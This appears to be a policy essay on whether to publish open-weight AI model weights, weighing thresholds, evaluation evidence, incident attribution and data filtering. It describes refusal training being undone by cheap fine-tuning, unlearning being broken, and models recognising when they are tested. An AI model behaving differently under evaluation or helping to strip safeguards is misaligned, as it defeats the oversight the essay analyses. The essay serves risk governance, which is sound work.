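In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the US Commerce Department, considered whether to restrict the weights of powerful models, promote their release, or monitor them while preparing to act. It chose monitoring in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. NTIA saw too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time, and too little evidence to rule them out permanently. It also thought a ban would make the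 missing evidence harder to collect.

The plan in NTIA's *Recommendations* has three steps:

1. Collect evidence about what open and closed models can do, and about their risks and benefits.
2. Compare the evidence with specified thresholds.
3. Act if the evidence crosses a threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits.

Each risk would have at least one early indicator, a threshold for that indicator and a list of possible responses. For hacking, the indicator might be the best closed model's score on a test of its ability to build cyberattacks. One response might be compulsory testing of any open-weight model before its developer publishes the weights.

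NTIA used closed models as indicators of what open-weight models will probably be able to do later, and called the lag between them the "policymaking runway". Published weights cannot be recalled, so restrictions work best if they are in place before an open-weight model has a dangerous capability. If the runway is four months, a government that needs one month to test a closed model and six to adopt a rule will be three months late. It has to agree on its response before a closed model reaches the capability threshold.

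NTIA also warned against relying on simple numbers as thresholds. President Biden's executive order on AI had defined the models of concern partly by size, requiring at least tens of billions of parameters. Within months, Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters was beating Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks, even though only the Llama 2 model met the size requirement.

President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). The government still collects evidence. NIST, which houses CAISI, published CAISI's tests of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and CAISI has since tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. But in June 2026 Zhang found no clear mechanism for turning such results into a restriction. When CAISI reported in September that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model yet at hacking, there was apparently no official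 threshold for deciding whether that result justified a restriction.

Companies' safety policies are also often imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%, so more precise commitments were possible.

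### Four dimensions and three tiers

The guide that Concordia AI and Zhipu published in November 2026 is unusual because a leading open-weight developer helped write it. Tse and colleagues assess a release along four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what oversight | The developer can no longer control either |
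| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do for an attacker | The most that a skilled attacker could extract now matters |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders can use the model too |

A release is unacceptable if it creates more risk than a society can absorb. Environment, threat source and capability together determine how much risk it creates, and resilience determines how much the society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula and ask for an overall judgement, so two reviewers could agree on every fact and still reach different decisions.

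A model that is too dangerous to release one year could be acceptable the next if defences improve. But defences also differ between countries, and published weights are available everywhere, so a developer that considers only the best-prepared country will underestimate the risk.

The guide distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and groups with resources similar to the developer's. A developer cannot dismiss a risk just because ordinary users lack the skill to remove safeguards, since one professional team can remove them and upload the result for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open-weight one.

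How much testing a model needs depends on its position relative to the best closed models:

| Position | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive testing, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring after release |
| At the closed frontier | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified tests, with developers and users governing themselves |

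The green, yellow and red zones determine what the developer does with the results. A green model must be acceptable even after someone has removed its refusals or trained it for harm. A yellow model needs precautions before its weights are public, because the developer cannot add them later. If a model crosses a red line in a field such as biology or hacking, the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer can no longer suspend the release, so hosting sites and defenders have to respond.

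### Well below the frontier and still dangerous

The three tiers measure distance from the best closed model, but a model's danger depends on what it can do. Suppose a model becomes seriously useful to criminals when it scores 100 on a hacking scale:

| | Best closed model | New open-weight model | Tier | Seriously useful to criminals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 90 | 88 | At the frontier | No |
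| Second year | 150 | 115 | Well below | Yes |

The guide would recommend lighter testing for the second model, although it is the only open-weight model in the example that could do serious damage.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it was good enough to finish an attack on a test network. Despite the lag, AISI warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". GLM-5.3 was also at least four months behind the best closed models when it built working attacks on six versions of Firefox.

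Tse and colleagues use the tiers to match scrutiny to marginal risk. But closed models are a poor baseline for measuring that risk, because they come with safeguards.

Two questions would work better than the tiers: whether a modified copy of the model could do serious harm, and whether people can already download an equally dangerous model. If a modified copy could not do serious harm, light testing is enough. If it could, and no equally dangerous model is public, the model needs the heaviest scrutiny, even if closed models are far ahead. If an equally dangerous model is already public, the release probably adds little risk by itself, though small increases from many releases can add up.

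The lightest tier also has a practical problem, because developers must test a model to place it in a tier, and simplified tests may miss a skill that would put it in a higher one. The guide reduces this danger by asking developers to test again whenever they change the training data, the later stages of training, the tools a model can use or the way they release it. That request would have applied to GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability came from further training on an older base model.

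### Who has to prove what

In July 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed that developers make models only as open as their demonstrated safety justifies. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science, the developer would check researchers' credentials before letting them download it, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do. Other researchers could run experiments on it in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

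The sandbox is a form of structured access and has the same strengths and weaknesses. Downloads for approved researchers are riskier, as the leak of LLaMA showed.

The larger difference between this proposal and the earlier American one is what happens when nobody is sure:

| Proposal | Who judges the evidence | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA | The government | Developers may publish |
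| Tse and colleagues | Mainly the developer | The developer allows a wider safety margin |
| Özcan and colleagues | Developers, using standards from government safety institutes | The weights stay restricted |

Evidence is usually inconclusive, so the choice of what to do in that case affects more releases than any threshold does. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in ineffective measures by acting early or leave people unprotected by waiting.

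"Demonstrated safety" is also a demanding standard. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that had to rule out every such danger could publish few, if any, strong models. A workable version of the standard would name the attackers, give testers the same resources, and allow publication if the testers fail.

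### Which way the evidence points

No single kind of evidence can settle most release decisions, but each should move them in a predictable direction:

| Evidence | Favours publishing | Favours waiting or withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in the dangerous skill | An equally skilled open-weight model is already public | This would be the first open-weight model with the skill |
| Worst-case testing | Skilled, well-funded testers get no dangerous help | They get it |
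| Trials with people | Novices do no better than with existing open-weight models | Novices do clearly better |
| Durability of safeguards | Removing them costs nearly as much as training a new model | Cheap fine-tuning removes them |
| State of defences | Most users have installed the important repairs | Defenders will soon finish important repairs |
| Incidents | Similar models have caused no harm, and investigators would have noticed it | Investigators trace serious harm to a similar model |

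How far open models lag behind closed ones in general should carry little weight in a release decision. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4 potentially dangerous in biology and related fields, while DeepSeek's updated R1, an open-weight model, scored higher on a combined benchmark. They present this as one company taking precautions with a model while another freely publishes a more capable one, but they concede that the benchmark did not measure the dangers Anthropic was worried about. R1 could have been better at mathematics and worse at virology, in which case publishing it would have added little to those dangers.

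Worst-case tests are more convincing when they find danger than when they don't. If testers get a model to plan a working attack, a criminal might too, but testers who fail may have had too little time or skill. Zhang therefore wants evaluators to describe the imagined attacker before they start, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly publish their plans before a trial so that they can't change the question to fit the results. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

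Trials with people measure more directly whether a model helps. Researchers give some participants the model and others a baseline, then compare how well they do. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with only the internet, 30% with the best existing open-weight model, and 32% with the new model after someone has removed its refusals. The new model raises the success rate by 22 percentage points over the internet alone, but by only two over a model people can already download.

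Such trials also need many participants. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that two-point difference would run from about −16 to +20 points. A developer could truthfully report that it had found no significant increase, even if the real increase was large.

Estimating harm takes more than a test score or a trial result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If 20 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success causes $10 million in damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 3% adds $10 million. A model that leaves the success rate at 2% but makes attempts cheaper, so that each group makes 15 a year, adds $40 million, and a test of success rates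 would not detect that increase.

How long a developer delays a release should depend on the state of defences, because a delay helps only if defenders use it. Each month in the autumn of 2026, maintainers of open-source software patched about 100 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. At that rate, they will need more than three and a half years to clear the backlog, and would patch less than 5% of it during a two-month delay. A developer can reasonably wait a few weeks for maintainers to fix a specific, dangerous flaw, but waiting for them to clear the whole backlog would amount to not publishing.

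### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

The case for publishing a model would be much stronger if its safeguards stayed in place afterward. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples can undo refusal training, and an attacker doesn't need to collect them because the model will write them if prompted. Unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge, tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

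Filtering the training data is more promising. The developer removes dangerous material before the model learns from it, so fine-tuning has less dangerous knowledge to restore. In the studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models whose developers had added safeguards afterwards, and they performed equally well on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

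How well filtering training data works depends on what the developer tries to remove. Casper and colleagues find that it works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and several studies have used it to reduce models' knowledge of dangerous biology. It has not given lasting protection against toxic language, willingness to answer harmful requests, or knowledge of narrow scientific topics. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering out hacking knowledge remains an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

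Even a perfect filter can't stop a user from pasting the information it removed into a prompt or letting the model search for it. Still, an attacker who has to find the right documents first is worse off than one who can ask the model directly.

Moonshot tried filtering for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found its frank account of the attempt unusual for a product launch. The company trained one version without the cuts for comparison. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the share of tasks each model solved on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

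| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open-weight | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering made the model somewhat less dangerous without making it safe. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over Kimi K3. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3 did.

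The comparison with DeepSeek's model is more favorable to Moonshot. The company wanted to avoid advancing what freely available models could do, and its released version scores lower on this test than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The version without the cuts would have set a new record for open-weight models.

Moonshot's success therefore depends on whether further training can undo its filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model learns from its main body of text. So Moonshot presumably removed hacking material only from that later stage. The best evidence that filtering lasts comes from models whose developers filtered the main body of text instead. An attacker might recover much of the missing skill by training Kimi K3.1 Pro on hacking exercises, so 90.5% is a better guess than 81% at what a well-funded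 attacker could get from it. Moonshot could test this by running that attack itself before it publishes its next model.

### What two quiet months are worth

Incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, but they come after release, so they can inform only the developer's decision about its next model. The absence of a catastrophe is evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how likely anyone was to notice harm. Özcan and colleagues take a stricter view, warning that such an absence "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety".

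Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a release is seriously harmful. Two months later, nobody has traced any serious harm to the model. If the release is harmful, the chance of such a quiet period is perhaps 60%, because criminals need time to prepare and investigators often cannot tell which model they used. If it is not harmful, the chance is 95%, allowing for the occasional false accusation. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that the release is harmful:

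(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

Two months without a known incident should lower the official's estimate from 50% to 39%, but the official still can't be confident that the release was safe.

The 60% depends heavily on how well investigators can trace attacks. It could come from an 80% chance that a harmful release leads to a serious attack within two months, and a 50% chance that investigators trace that attack to the model. The table changes only the chance of tracing it:

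| Chance of tracing an attack | Chance of a quiet period if the release is harmful | New estimate after a quiet period | New estimate after a traced attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 49% | 62% |
| 50% | 60% | 39% | 89% |
| 90% | 28% | 23% | 94% |

If investigators trace only a tenth of attacks, a quiet period provides almost no evidence. An apparent link to the model is also only moderately convincing, because false accusations are nearly as common as correct ones. GLM-5.3 was probably closer to this case than to the middle row, since reported hacks rose in October 2026 and nobody could establish how much AI had contributed. The model's quiet September should therefore have changed few people's views.

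Waiting longer helps only if it gives investigators new chances to notice harm. If every two months gave them an independent chance, six months with no harm found would lower the estimate in the middle row to 20%. But if they can't see the harm because criminals run the model on their own machines, they probably won't see it later either, and another four months will add little evidence.

Better attribution is therefore worthwhile, although it does not directly prevent attacks. Tse and colleagues list methods for identifying which base model a modified copy came from, and for marking weights so that people can recognise copies. A determined attacker can defeat both. Tse and colleagues also recommend shared incident reporting and monitoring comparable closed models for abuse, which may show how criminals use the open ones. Investigators could also record which model an attacker used whenever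 they find a copy on a seized machine.

The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose publishing the next model would bring benefits worth 10 units, and serious harm would mean a loss of 30. Publishing is worthwhile only if the chance of serious harm is below a third. If the official applies the same estimate to the next model, the chance after a quiet period is 39% when investigators trace half of all attacks, which favours withholding the model, and 23% when they trace 90%, which favours publishing it. If serious harm would mean a loss of 200 units, as it might in biology, the limit is 5%, and no quiet period in the table brings the estimate that low.
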